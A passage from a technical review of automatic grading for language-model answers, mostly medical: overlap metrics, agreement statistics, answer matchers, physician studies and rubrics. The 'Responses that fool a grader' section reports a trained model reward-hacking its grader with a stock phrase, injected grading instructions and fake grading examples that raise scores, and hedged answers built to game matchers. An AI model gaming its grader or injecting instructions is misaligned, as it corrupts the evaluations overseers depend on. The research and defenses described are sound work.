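|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the texts are identical | 0 | 0 |
| Token F1 | Shared words | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-2 | Shared pairs of neighbouring words | 0 | 0.83 |
| Embedding similarity | Closeness of meaning, as a number | Probably high | Probably high |
| Model judge without a reference | Whether the answer is true | Accepts, if it knows what lithium does | Rejects, if it knows what lithium does |
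| Answer matching | Whether the answer means the same as the reference | Accepts, if it knows the synonym | Rejects |
| Rubric | Points for each item on a list | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. The reference, the wrong answer and the paraphrase each have seven words. The wrong answer shares six words with the reference, while the paraphrase shares only "to". ROUGE is a family of similar measures developed for summaries.

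Embedding similarity uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then computes the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the paraphrase should score much higher than it does under word overlap. But the wrong answer differs from the reference only in the name of a hormone, so it should also score well, and there may be no cutoff that separates it from the paraphrase.

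A rubric for this question might give two points for naming vasopressin by any of its names, and one for saying that the kidneys don't respond to it, rather than that the body doesn't make it. Rubrics, which a model usually applies, are more useful for long answers with several parts, such as a treatment plan.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured the errors of several of these methods on answers that five systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave to general-knowledge questions. Annotators looked up the facts themselves and labelled 384 answers correct or incorrect. The table also includes containment, which accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, and BEM, a small model trained to recognise equivalent answers.

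| Grader | Credit given to wrong answers | Credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1% | 82% |
| Token F1 | 7% | 67% |
| Containment | 6% | 28% |
| BEM | 40% | 15% |
| Answer matching (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 3% | 20% |

Exact match probably did so badly because chatbots tend to answer in sentences, while reference answers are often a few words. Answer matching made the fewest errors overall, but it still rejected a fifth of the correct answers, mostly because of the references rather than the matcher.

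### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high even when one of the graders is useless. If a person accepts 90 of 100 answers, a program that accepts everything will agree with that person 90% of the time, although it never detects a mistake.

Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that two graders would reach by luck. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, both Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are

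(*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Kappa and pi differ in how they calculate *P*ₑ. Let *p* and *q* be the shares of answers that the two graders accept. Kappa uses each grader's own rate, so *P*ₑ = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Pi assumes that both graders share one underlying rate, as *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) explains. Pi uses the average *m* = (*p* + *q*)/2, so *P*ₑ = *m*² + (1 − *m*)².

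| Program, compared with a person who accepts 90 of 100 answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 | 90% | 0 | −0.05 |
| Rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones | 90% | 0.62 | 0.61 |

For the second program, *m* is 0.85 and *P*ₑ is 0.745, so pi is 0.155/0.255, or 0.61. Both measures distinguish between the two programs, which raw agreement can't do.

Chandak and colleagues chose pi over kappa for their study of graders because, for a fixed level of raw agreement, kappa rises as the two graders' acceptance rates move apart. Kappa therefore gives a higher score to a grader that is more lenient or stricter than the human grader, which is why it is slightly higher than pi in both rows of the table. Chandak and colleagues also point out that guessing inflates raw agreement. A grader that can assess only 60% of answers and tosses a coin for the rest will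 be right 80% of the time.

### Agreement on mathematics problems

Chandak and colleagues began with the hard MATH problems that they had given Qwen2.5-7B with and without options. They compared the results of each scoring method with those of software that checks mathematical answers.

| Scoring method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
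| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Checking each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Completion likelihood (cloze scoring) | 0.07 |

The two DeepSeek-V3 rows are the clearest comparison because the same model graded the same responses, and only its access to the reference answer differed. A matcher about 400 times smaller also did far better than DeepSeek-V3 did when it lacked the reference.

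The last three rows are harder to interpret because Qwen2.5-7B answered each problem again in another format. The disagreement therefore includes the ordinary variation between two attempts at a hard problem, which would also appear between two free-text attempts.

When the model checked each option separately, it had to accept the correct answer and reject every distractor. It scored about 50%, close to its 52% on free-text answers graded by answer matching. But with pass rates near one half, a pi of 0.43 means that the two methods disagreed on more than a quarter of the problems. A scoring method can therefore produce a nearly correct average but incorrect results on individual questions.

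### Answers that people graded

Grading mathematics doesn't require a model, so the more important test used questions with answers in ordinary language. Two of the authors, who could use calculators and web search, graded responses from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B. They graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro questions, spending about a minute on each, and 792 responses to GPQA Diamond questions, spending about five minutes on each question and its four responses. The comparison kept only the questions that both considered suitable for free text: 493 from MMLU-Pro and the 126 from GPQA Diamond mentioned earlier.

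On both benchmarks, the two human graders agreed with each other most closely. Recent DeepSeek and Llama models used as matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the other human did, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. Every judge without a reference did worse than these matchers, and multiple choice did worse still. When DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors came from accepting wrong answers, so such judges tend to inflate scores.

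*When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, a 2026 study of graders for software documentation, found a flaw in many comparisons of automatic and human graders. It reports that when human graders disagree, pooling their verdicts into one label can make a model grader seem to equal or surpass them. Chandak and colleagues avoided this by comparing every grader with one of the annotators.

A more serious limitation is that the annotators also graded by matching each response to the reference answer, because nobody is an expert in every subject. If a reference answer was wrong, a judge that accepted a correct response would have been marked wrong.

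Feng and colleagues, whose annotators didn't see the references, estimate that about 30% of the answers the original dataset marked wrong were factually correct. In tests during development, yes-or-no answer matching wrongly accepted five of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. The two studies are compatible because modern matchers can compare an answer with a reference about as well as people can, but will usually reject a correct answer that the reference doesn't cover.

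A grader can check other evidence in those cases. Feng and colleagues built one that accepts answers that match the reference and checks the others against notes from Wikipedia. It searches using only the question, so a wrong answer can't influence which evidence it finds. This grader withheld 8% of the credit that correct answers should have received, compared with 20% for plain matching, but it gave wrong answers 7% of the credit, compared with 3% for plain matching.

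### What grading costs

Answer matching need not cost more than multiple choice, even though it uses a second model for grading. Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of testing 17 models on both benchmarks. Most of the cost came from generating the responses, and every model wrote more when it had options, partly because it tried again when its answer wasn't listed. The shorter free-text responses saved enough money to cover the grading. With DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, the total cost was no higher than for multiple choice, and with Llama 4 Scout it was lower.

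These figures cover only the running of an existing test. Annotators first have to find the questions that work without answer options, which takes each of them one to five minutes per question and could easily cost more than the computing.

### When comparing is easier than judging

A judge without a reference answer may have to solve the problem to decide whether a response is correct. When a question has only one right answer, judging is no harder than answering, because anyone who can produce that answer can compare a response with it. In practice, though, judging may not be much easier. When Chandak and colleagues asked Qwen models to check each option separately on MMLU-Pro and MATH, the models did about as well as when they wrote their own answers. A matcher, which is given the reference answer, usually needs only to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit.

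This difference matters most when the model under test is as good as any available grader. Some researchers try to correct a judge's bias by having people grade a small sample. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half. A matcher can often avoid this limit because it can accurately grade answers to questions it couldn't have answered itself.

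When a question has many right answers, comparing a response with a reference answer can be harder than checking the response directly. If the task is to name an odd number and the reference is 7, a matcher should reject 13, even though 13 is clearly odd. If a model has to design a network with a certain property, a program may be able to test for the property quickly but take much longer to check whether two networks are the same. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can also have almost nothing in common.

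Matchers also fail when the reference conflicts with the model's own knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with false ones and told 13 models to grade by the reference alone. An ideal matcher would then accept answers that agreed with the false reference and reject true ones. On science questions with plausible false references, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%.

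The models mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the false reference. When the replacement reference agreed with what a model already believed, its accuracy hardly changed, so the errors came from the conflict between the reference and the model's beliefs, not from the unusual task. More detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem. Training for reasoning seems to have helped, since the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost much less accuracy than the ordinary version.

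A grading model that overrides the reference answer grades more accurately if the reference is wrong, but less accurately if the reference is newer than the model's training data, as it might be after a change in treatment guidelines. In both cases, the grade depends partly on what the model learned about the subject in training.

### Responses that fool a grader

Agreement studies usually test graders on honest attempts to answer. A grader that does well on these can still accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this while training a model by reinforcement learning, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. A second model decided the reward by comparing the first model's answers with references. The first model stopped solving problems and wrote only a stock phrase for introducing a solution, which the second model kept accepting.

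The researchers then tested graders on ten responses with no content, such as a punctuation mark or an opening phrase, across five sets of questions. Every grader had the reference answer.

| Grader | Empty responses accepted, on average | Highest rate for one response on one question set | Kappa with people on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
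| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as closely as GPT-4o did, but it accepted empty responses more than four times as often. A high kappa therefore doesn't guarantee that a grader is hard to manipulate.

Zhao and colleagues retrained the grader in the last row on an existing set of graded answers, to which they added 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. The retraining worked on phrases the grader had not seen in training and did not reduce its agreement with people. Having the grader reason step by step and take a majority vote was unreliable, since it lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%. Hiding the question from the grader cut the share of empty responses that Qwen2.5-72B accepted on arithmetic from 87.6% to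 zero. On the two sets of general questions, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. A grader often needs to see this kind of question to understand the answer.

Responses can also contain instructions to the grader. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, added such text to students' answers to 30 questions and had five models grade the answers with rubrics. The score rose in 56.9% of attempts on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, but all five models were vulnerable to a long series of fake grading examples in which poor answers received full marks.

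Warning the grader about such text helped somewhat and barely changed the scores of honest answers. A separate model that screened answers before grading helped more. Attacks using the fake examples still succeeded 40% to 84% of the time with a warning, depending on the grader, and 15% to 23% with the best screening model. The 15% to 23% range depends on the assumption that the evaluator can recover the original score of every answer the screen catches.

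The risk that a model will exploit its grader's weaknesses is normally low when it takes a benchmark. The risk is greater when developers train the model against the same kind of grader that later tests it, because training can reward answers that exploit those weaknesses, even if nobody intended it. Chandak and colleagues suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only with a model grader.

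### Answers that list several possibilities

A model could also hedge by naming several answers, to raise the chance that one will match. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) told two models to be vague and offer several answers when unsure. They also tested padded responses and ones that began with the correct answer but later contradicted it. In most cases these tactics lowered the average score.

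With yes-or-no grading on GPQA Diamond, hedging turned a rejected response into an accepted one on at most 9.4% of questions. When the matcher could give partial credit, hedging raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions. This comparison makes partial credit look weaker than it is, because even a rise of 0.1 counted as a success. The small model Gemma 2 2B gave far higher scores than the other three matchers, including full marks on some sets of questions.

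These results are only mildly reassuring about hedged medical answers. In the paper's example, the original response states that certain wavelengths are one-ninth as long, while the hedged version states only that they are shorter. A matcher should reject the hedged version. A response such as "vasopressin or aldosterone" is harder to grade because it includes the full correct answer.

How to grade a response that names several candidates is a matter of policy. Chandak and colleagues told their matcher to allow additional correct answers, but their prompt has no explicit rule for additional wrong ones. Feng and colleagues' grader gives such a response about a quarter of a mark, and CRAFT-MD gave none. Rules about detail differ too. Chandak and colleagues' matcher would accept "Hodgkin's lymphoma" when the reference is "lymphoma" and reject the reverse, while CRAFT-MD did the opposite. Two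 free-text scores are comparable only if the graders followed the same rules.

A response can contain the reference answer by accident. In five responses from *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, a 2026 study of how models use stored conversations, the model said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to include the reference answer. These responses earn credit if the grading rule is read literally.

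### Graders that prefer their own family

Language models tend to favour their own answers when they act as judges. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the rank a model gave its own answer and the average rank the other seven gave it. For example, if a model ranks its own answer first and the others rank it fourth on average, its bias is three places.

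All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen 3.8 27B, at 0.32. Without the rubric, the average bias was similar, at 1.26 places, and showing who wrote each answer reduced it by only 0.09. The models therefore seem to respond to something in the answers, such as their style or the kind of evidence they use. Longer answers also ranked higher, by 1.31 places for each doubling in length.

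The measure shows that a model grades its own answers differently from the other models, but not which grades are correct. The researchers had not finished a physician review that could help settle this. One likely source of bias is that the same false information may lead a model to make a false claim in an answer and then accept that claim when grading.

A reference answer should reduce self-preference, because the grader no longer has to judge correctness on its own. Chandak and colleagues found no sign of self-preference in their matchers. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, found it with and without references. A reference probably helps most when the answer is short, because style can influence the grade more when the answer is long.

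Grading with a different model from the same company may not remove the bias. In the medical study, pairs of models from one family favoured their family's answers by an average of 1.27 places, though this includes each model's preference for its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated the family effect separately from self-preference and found it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. Using graders from several families reduces the influence of any one bias.

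### When the grader changes

A benchmark score can also change because a company updates or withdraws the model that grades the answers. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, uses Qwen3-32B as its grader and gives it the reference answers. On 300 responses, Qwen3-32B's verdicts matched those of people 92.67% of the time, those of GPT-5.4 92.8% of the time, and those of GPT-5.2 91.8% of the time. Switching to GPT-5.4 would therefore change about 7% of the verdicts. The benchmark score could move by about 7 points if all the changes went the same way, and hardly at all if they cancelled out.

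The ranking of models changed little when Chandak and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B as the matcher. A few models changed places, but none of the changes was statistically significant. They recommend choosing one matcher with downloadable weights and keeping it, because no company can alter the evaluator's copy. An evaluator who saves the responses can also regrade old and new models with the same matcher.

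Keeping the grader fixed makes scores repeatable, but not necessarily correct. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with people's. Averaging several runs reduces random variation but not consistent errors. A matcher that treats vasopressin and antidiuretic hormone as different substances will tend to do so in every run.

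## Studies of automatic grading for biomedical answers

Medical answers are harder to grade than mathematical ones, for which even small answer matchers performed nearly as well as software that checks answers exactly. Two medical answers can name the same drug without sharing any words, and one wrong word can reverse a treatment recommendation. Doctors also disagree about which answers are correct, and guidelines change.

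### Small differences that matter

| Difficulty | Reference answer | Model's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Vitamin K | Phylloquinone | Right |
| Brand name | Warfarin | Coumadin | Right |
| Abbreviation | Multiple sclerosis | MS | Right here, but MS can also mean mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve |
| Level of detail | Blood group O negative (the universal donor) | Blood group O | Wrong, because O positive blood is unsafe for many patients |
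| Dose and unit | Adrenaline, 0.5 mg | Adrenaline, 500 micrograms | Right, but "0.5 g" would be a thousandfold overdose |
| Negation | Clot-dissolving drugs are contraindicated | Clot-dissolving drugs are indicated | Wrong, and possibly fatal |
| Left and right | Right middle cerebral artery | Left middle cerebral artery | Wrong |
| Several treatments | Lisinopril for high blood pressure | Amlodipine | Usually acceptable, since both are standard first choices |
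| Changed guideline | Start daily aspirin in a healthy 65-year-old | Don't start aspirin | Right under current US guidance, though the reference was once common advice |

Word overlap misgrades several of these answers. Token F1 gives 0.75 to the answer that names the wrong artery and 0 to "phylloquinone", which is correct. *Medmarks* uses language models as judges instead, because overlap measures tend to fail on abbreviations and synonyms.

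A model with medical knowledge can recognise a synonym, but grading the last two rows also requires deciding how far to defer to the reference answer. When a medical expert reviewed 150 questions for Bazoge, nine had incorrect reference answers and seven had answers that were correct when written but no longer match medical advice. *Medmarks* notes that some new judge models have enough knowledge to correct a poor reference.

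### Ten physicians and nine model graders

The vitamin K and blood group examples come from the grading instructions of Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026). Their study, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, used German medical students' revision flashcards, each a sentence with one missing term. Five models from 2025 filled the gap on 26,598 cards, and the researchers chose 3,800 cards for physicians to grade. On four-fifths of these, no model had reproduced the reference answer exactly.

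Ten physicians marked answers as correct, incorrect or beyond their expertise. All ten graded the same 200 cards. Two physicians graded each of the remaining 3,600 cards, and the tenth helped when the two did not reach a majority. The physicians could see the reference answer but used it only as guidance. Their instructions were to accept synonyms and more specific terms, but to reject an answer that lacked a necessary detail.

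Four-fifths of the cards had no verbatim match, so exact matching would have marked every answer on them wrong. The physicians accepted 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers on those cards.

The physicians often disagreed. On the shared cards, kappa between pairs of physicians averaged 0.61, and raw agreement was 84%. On the other cards, the first two physicians left about 15% of the answers unresolved.

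Philipp and colleagues then had nine models grade the same answers. The table compares the grades from six of these models with the physicians' majority verdict on the 200 shared cards. For a fair comparison, the first row compares each physician with the majority of the other nine. The last column covers all 3,800 cards.

| Grader | Kappa | Raw agreement | Answers it declined to grade |
|---|---|---|---|
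| Typical physician | 0.709 | 88.3% | 2.7% on the easiest cards, 13.7% on the hardest |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 87.8% | None |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 84.5% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.595 | 83.6% | 0.05% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 82.0% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 78.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 69.2% | 6.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash graded about as well as a typical physician, although the 95% interval for its kappa was wide, from 0.62 to 0.75. The best combination of five models, chosen using these same cards, did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone. Agreement might be higher on an ordinary mix of cards, since the researchers deliberately included many that were hard to grade. Each answer was only a word or short term, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model would grade a treatment plan.

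The last column shows that physicians declined more often as the questions got harder, but the two best model graders never declined. The two small models declined most often, but their rate did not rise consistently with difficulty. A benchmark that sends uncertain answers to a physician can't rely on these graders to identify them.

Five of the grading models had also answered the cards. Four of them marked their own answers more favourably than models from other families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points, while Qwen3-4B marked its own more harshly, by 4 points. Five of six comparisons within a model family also showed favouritism, of 4 to 12 points. These differences could change a ranking, because the best two of the five models were only 9 points apart in the physicians' grading.

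Some of this apparent favouritism may be general leniency. The researchers compared each model's marks for its own answers with other graders' marks for the same answers, so a model that marked all answers leniently would seem to favour itself. Subtracting the extra marks it gave to unrelated models' answers would separate leniency from favouritism. The ranking method that Ansari and colleagues used avoids this problem, because a grader can't rank every answer above average.

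### The Polish examination study

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, tested 21 models on 38,431 exam questions for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. They could change the format of 68% of the questions. The table shows how the strongest model, Qwen3.5-122B, performed with three kinds of change to the Polish final medical exam.

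| Change to the question | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| List the true statements, instead of choosing an option such as "1 and 2" | 84.0% | 62.8% |
| Select every correct option, with no option such as "A and B are correct" | 82.5% | 55.3% |
| Choose "none of the answers is correct", which replaces the key | 88.3% | 52.8% |

Across all the exams, these changes lowered the model's score by about 28 points in English and 31 in Polish. Part of the drop in the first two rows came from fewer lucky guesses, because three separate statements allow eight combinations instead of five options, and a partly correct list earned no points.

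When "none" became the correct answer, the medical model MediPhi's score rose from 33.5% to 61.0% on the Polish version of the exam but fell from 63.5% to 20.1% on the English version. Lasik and colleagues suspect that the model favoured "none" in Polish.

The fourth change removed the answer options. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% on free-text questions, compared with 75.1% on the complete multiple-choice exams. The free-text questions were a selected subset, and the paper gives no multiple-choice score for that subset, so the 12-point difference does not isolate the effect of the format.

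DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the free-text answers. To check its grading, six medical experts each graded 200 answers from four smaller models, including 15 that all six graded. The researchers excluded one expert whose verdicts on the shared answers differed from the others', and removed 167 gradings in which an expert had judged the question invalid. On the remaining 743 answers, agreement between the model and the experts had a kappa of 0.649.

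The experts accepted 220 of these answers and DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted 270. Those totals and the kappa are enough to work out approximately how the verdicts overlapped:

| | Expert accepted | Expert rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model grader accepted | 187 | 83 |
| Model grader rejected | 33 | 440 |

By this calculation, the experts had rejected almost a third of the answers that the model grader passed. The grader failed 15% of the right answers and passed 16% of the wrong ones, but there were more than twice as many wrong answers. The same grader would therefore raise a weak model's score and lower a strong one's. At the same error rates, a model that was right 30% of the time would score about 37%, and one that was right 90% of the time would score about 78%.

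The result of 0.649 is close to the agreement among the German physicians (0.61) but far below the agreement among the Polish experts (0.921). The Polish figure was calculated after the researchers excluded the dissenting expert, and it comes from just 15 answers, the same ones they had used to decide on the exclusion. The German figure is probably a better guide to how often doctors disagree.

### What graders overlooked

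To find out why experts and models disagreed, a senior physician reviewed 74 answers on which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven model graders. The seven included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The physician set aside three questions whose official answers conflicted with current medical knowledge and labelled the rest. Some answers fitted more than one label.

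| Feature of the answer | Answers | Accepted by the expert | Rejected by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected content, plus an error in unnecessary extra material | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Valid reading of the question that differs from the answer key | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Less detail than the answer key | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Invented medical term | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Real medical term used wrongly | 4 | 1 | 3 |
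| Misspelt medical term | 10 | 1 | 9 |

Lasik and colleagues conclude that model graders rely on overlap with the reference answer, while experts focus more on clinical and language errors. This is clearest in the first row, where all seven models accepted answers that contained the expected content despite other mistakes that the experts considered important. In the second row, the models usually rejected reasonable answers because those answers didn't match the key.

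The evidence for excessive strictness is weaker than that for excessive leniency. The excluded expert had graded 28 of the 71 answers. Without that expert's verdicts, all 14 answers with errors in extra material remain, but the number of valid alternative readings falls from 20 to 7. The review covers only cases where the models were unanimous, so it doesn't establish how often either problem occurs across all answers.

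Some errors that experts penalised may not matter to a patient. A misspelt disease name is often harmless, but a misspelt drug name could lead to the wrong prescription. Grading instructions could distinguish between these errors and require the grader to check the whole answer, including unrequested material.

### When the metric changes the ranking

Bazoge scored the same French free-text answers with measures including BLEU-4 and BERTScore, and with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the reference answers. BLEU-4 measures overlap in sequences of up to four words, while BERTScore uses embeddings to compare the meanings of words.

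| System | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-4 | BERTScore | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.3 | 1.9 | 76.9 | 82.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.7 | 2.0 | 76.7 | 74.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15.2 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 1.6 | 74.9 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 13.3 | 1.6 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| Program that copies the start of the question | 7.9 | 0.7 | 72.6 | 10.1 |

DeepSeek-R1 scores higher than o3 on both overlap measures, but o3 is 8 points ahead in the judge's scores. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o are level on ROUGE-1, but their scores from the judge differ by nearly 17 points.

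BERTScore ranks the copying program above the distilled Llama model, even though the copying program never answers a question. The Llama model often replied with only a letter, which would have lowered its score. But the copying program also scores 72.6 against the best model's 76.9, so BERTScore is mostly measuring whether the text is French and about medicine.

The judge's ranking is more believable, although Bazoge reports no physician check of its grades. *MedLoCoMo* (2026), a test about patients' hospital histories, found a similar reversal. Qwen3.5-27B beat GPT-5.1 on token F1, 26.1 to 21.1, but scored lower with a model judge, 56.1% to 64.2%. The reference answers had at most ten words, so token F1 would have penalised correct answers that were longer.

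Model-graded rankings can also agree closely with multiple choice. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *EHRNote-ChatQA*, gave 23 models questions about patients' discharge summaries in both formats, with GPT-5.4 grading the free text. The two sets of scores on the clinical questions had a correlation of 0.95. However, the multiple-choice scores on the full benchmark ranged from 43% to 98%, and almost any reasonable grader would rank such different models similarly. The models also had access to the summaries, so they needed to recall less than in an exam.

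### How BioASQ scores its answers

BioASQ is a long-running competition in which systems use biomedical research papers to answer questions. Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues (2026) describe its fourteenth edition in *Overview of BioASQ 2026*. That edition's question-answering task uses a different scoring method for each kind of answer.

A factoid question has a short answer, such as the name of the virus best known for causing infectious mononucleosis (BioASQ's example). A system returns a ranked list of candidates. Under strict accuracy, it gets credit only if the first candidate is correct, while under lenient accuracy it gets credit if any candidate in the list is correct. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/*r* over all the questions, where *r* is the position of the first correct candidate. If a system lists cytomegalovirus and then Epstein–Barr virus, it gets 0 for strict accuracy,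 1 for lenient accuracy and 1/2 for reciprocal rank.

BioASQ's reference answers include synonyms, so "EBV" or "human herpesvirus 4" can match "Epstein-Barr virus". Since the fifth edition, the rules have not allowed competitors to submit their own synonyms. This stops systems from padding their answers with alternative names, but it makes scores depend on how complete the organisers' lists are.

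A list question asks for several names, such as all the drugs that block a particular enzyme. Precision is the share of the system's names that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct names that the system gives. The F-measure is their harmonic mean. If there are four correct drugs and a system names three drugs, two of which are correct, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F-measure is 0.57.

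Summary questions, such as how to treat mononucleosis, need a paragraph-length response, which BioASQ calls an ideal answer. Systems also write ideal answers for the other question types. A program measures each ideal answer's overlap with a reference paragraph using ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-SU4, which also counts pairs of words separated by a few others. Human assessors score the answer's readability, recall, precision and repetition. The results page for BioASQ's *Task 14b* warns that answers with good ROUGE scores do not always get good scores from the assessors.

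The score for yes-or-no questions averages the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers, so that a system can't score well by always answering "yes". In the first set of results in 2026, one system had 52.9% accuracy but an average F1 of only 0.35, the same figures a program would get by answering "yes" every time. Another system reached 94.1% accuracy on yes-or-no questions but 43.5% strict accuracy on factoids and an F-measure of 0.20 on lists. These differences don't directly measure how much harder it is to produce a name, because lucky guesses raise scores on yes-or-no questions and missing synonyms can lower them on the others.

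### Grading with physicians' rubrics

Most medical advice is too long to grade against a list of synonyms. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 health conversations. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that these rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, some worth positive points and some negative. GPT-4.1 checks whether a reply meets each criterion. The reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available.

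Suppose a parent writes that a child with a peanut allergy has hives and is wheezing. An invented rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the adrenaline injector as the treatment | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Tells the parent to call an ambulance | +8 | Met | Met |
| Explains how to position the child | +2 | Not met | Not met |
| Suggests trying an antihistamine first and waiting | −9 | Met | Not met |
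| Score out of 20 | | 9 (45%) | 8 (40%) |

If the reference answer were just "use the adrenaline injector", a matcher might give Reply A full marks for containing the expected treatment. The rubric catches its dangerous delay. Rubrics can also penalise missing steps, unjustified certainty and a failure to ask for important information, which a one-line reference doesn't cover. But rubrics can't reliably catch errors their writers didn't foresee, such as an invented drug.

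The example also shows a weakness of adding up points, since Reply A scores higher than Reply B even though Reply A's advice to wait could lead to the child's death. An evaluator concerned with safety could instead fail any reply that meets a criterion for dangerous behavior, or report such replies separately.

Negative points affect real comparisons. *EvidenceAgentBench* describes benchmarks from the company micro1 on interpreting pathology reports and writing clinical-trial documents. Penalties for unsupported additions accounted for most of the separation between the leading models. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, and about 30% of the 41,180 criteria described content to avoid.

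*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases, gives each case 30 criteria, compared with a median of 11 in HealthBench. A reply that falls below the threshold of ten criteria gets no credit. This prevents a very thin answer from earning a few easy points, but counting criteria doesn't by itself stop good advice from outweighing dangerous advice. The benchmark uses two graders, GPT-5.1 and a small Qwen model trained under physicians' supervision.

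On HealthBench, GPT-4.1's agreement with physicians had a macro-F1 of 0.709, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". This was close to the agreement between physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always chose "met" would score about 0.44. Physicians disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. They disagreed most often about whether a reply should have asked for more information (30.0%), and the rate for emergency referrals was 25.8%.

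This agreement test covers only part of HealthBench, because the physicians' 60,896 grades concern 34 general criteria that many conversations share. In the study of Google's Overviews, 85% of the criteria were each written for a single conversation. The published agreement figure doesn't cover such criteria, though they might be easier to grade, since they often name a specific fact.

The criteria can also be wrong. *Position* (2026) compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later version, with medical guidelines. It excluded 150 that were not clinical, and a model-based check found support in the guidelines for 881 of the remaining 985 (89%). Another 28 contradicted the guidelines, 67 were not covered by them, and nine concerned matters on which the guidelines described a lack of consensus or evidence. A reply that followed the guidelines could therefore lose points on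 a few criteria.

### False passes and false fails

A false pass is a wrong answer graded as correct, and a false fail is a correct answer graded as wrong. Neither error is clearly worse for measuring the format gap, since false fails make the gap look wider and false passes make it look narrower.

A false pass does more harm than a false fail when someone uses the score to argue that a medical system is safe. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 950 right and 50 wrong, and the grader makes errors at the rates estimated from the Polish study. The grader rejects about 143 right answers and 42 wrong ones. A physician can read those 185 answers and restore the right ones, so the false fails take time to review but needn't affect the final result.

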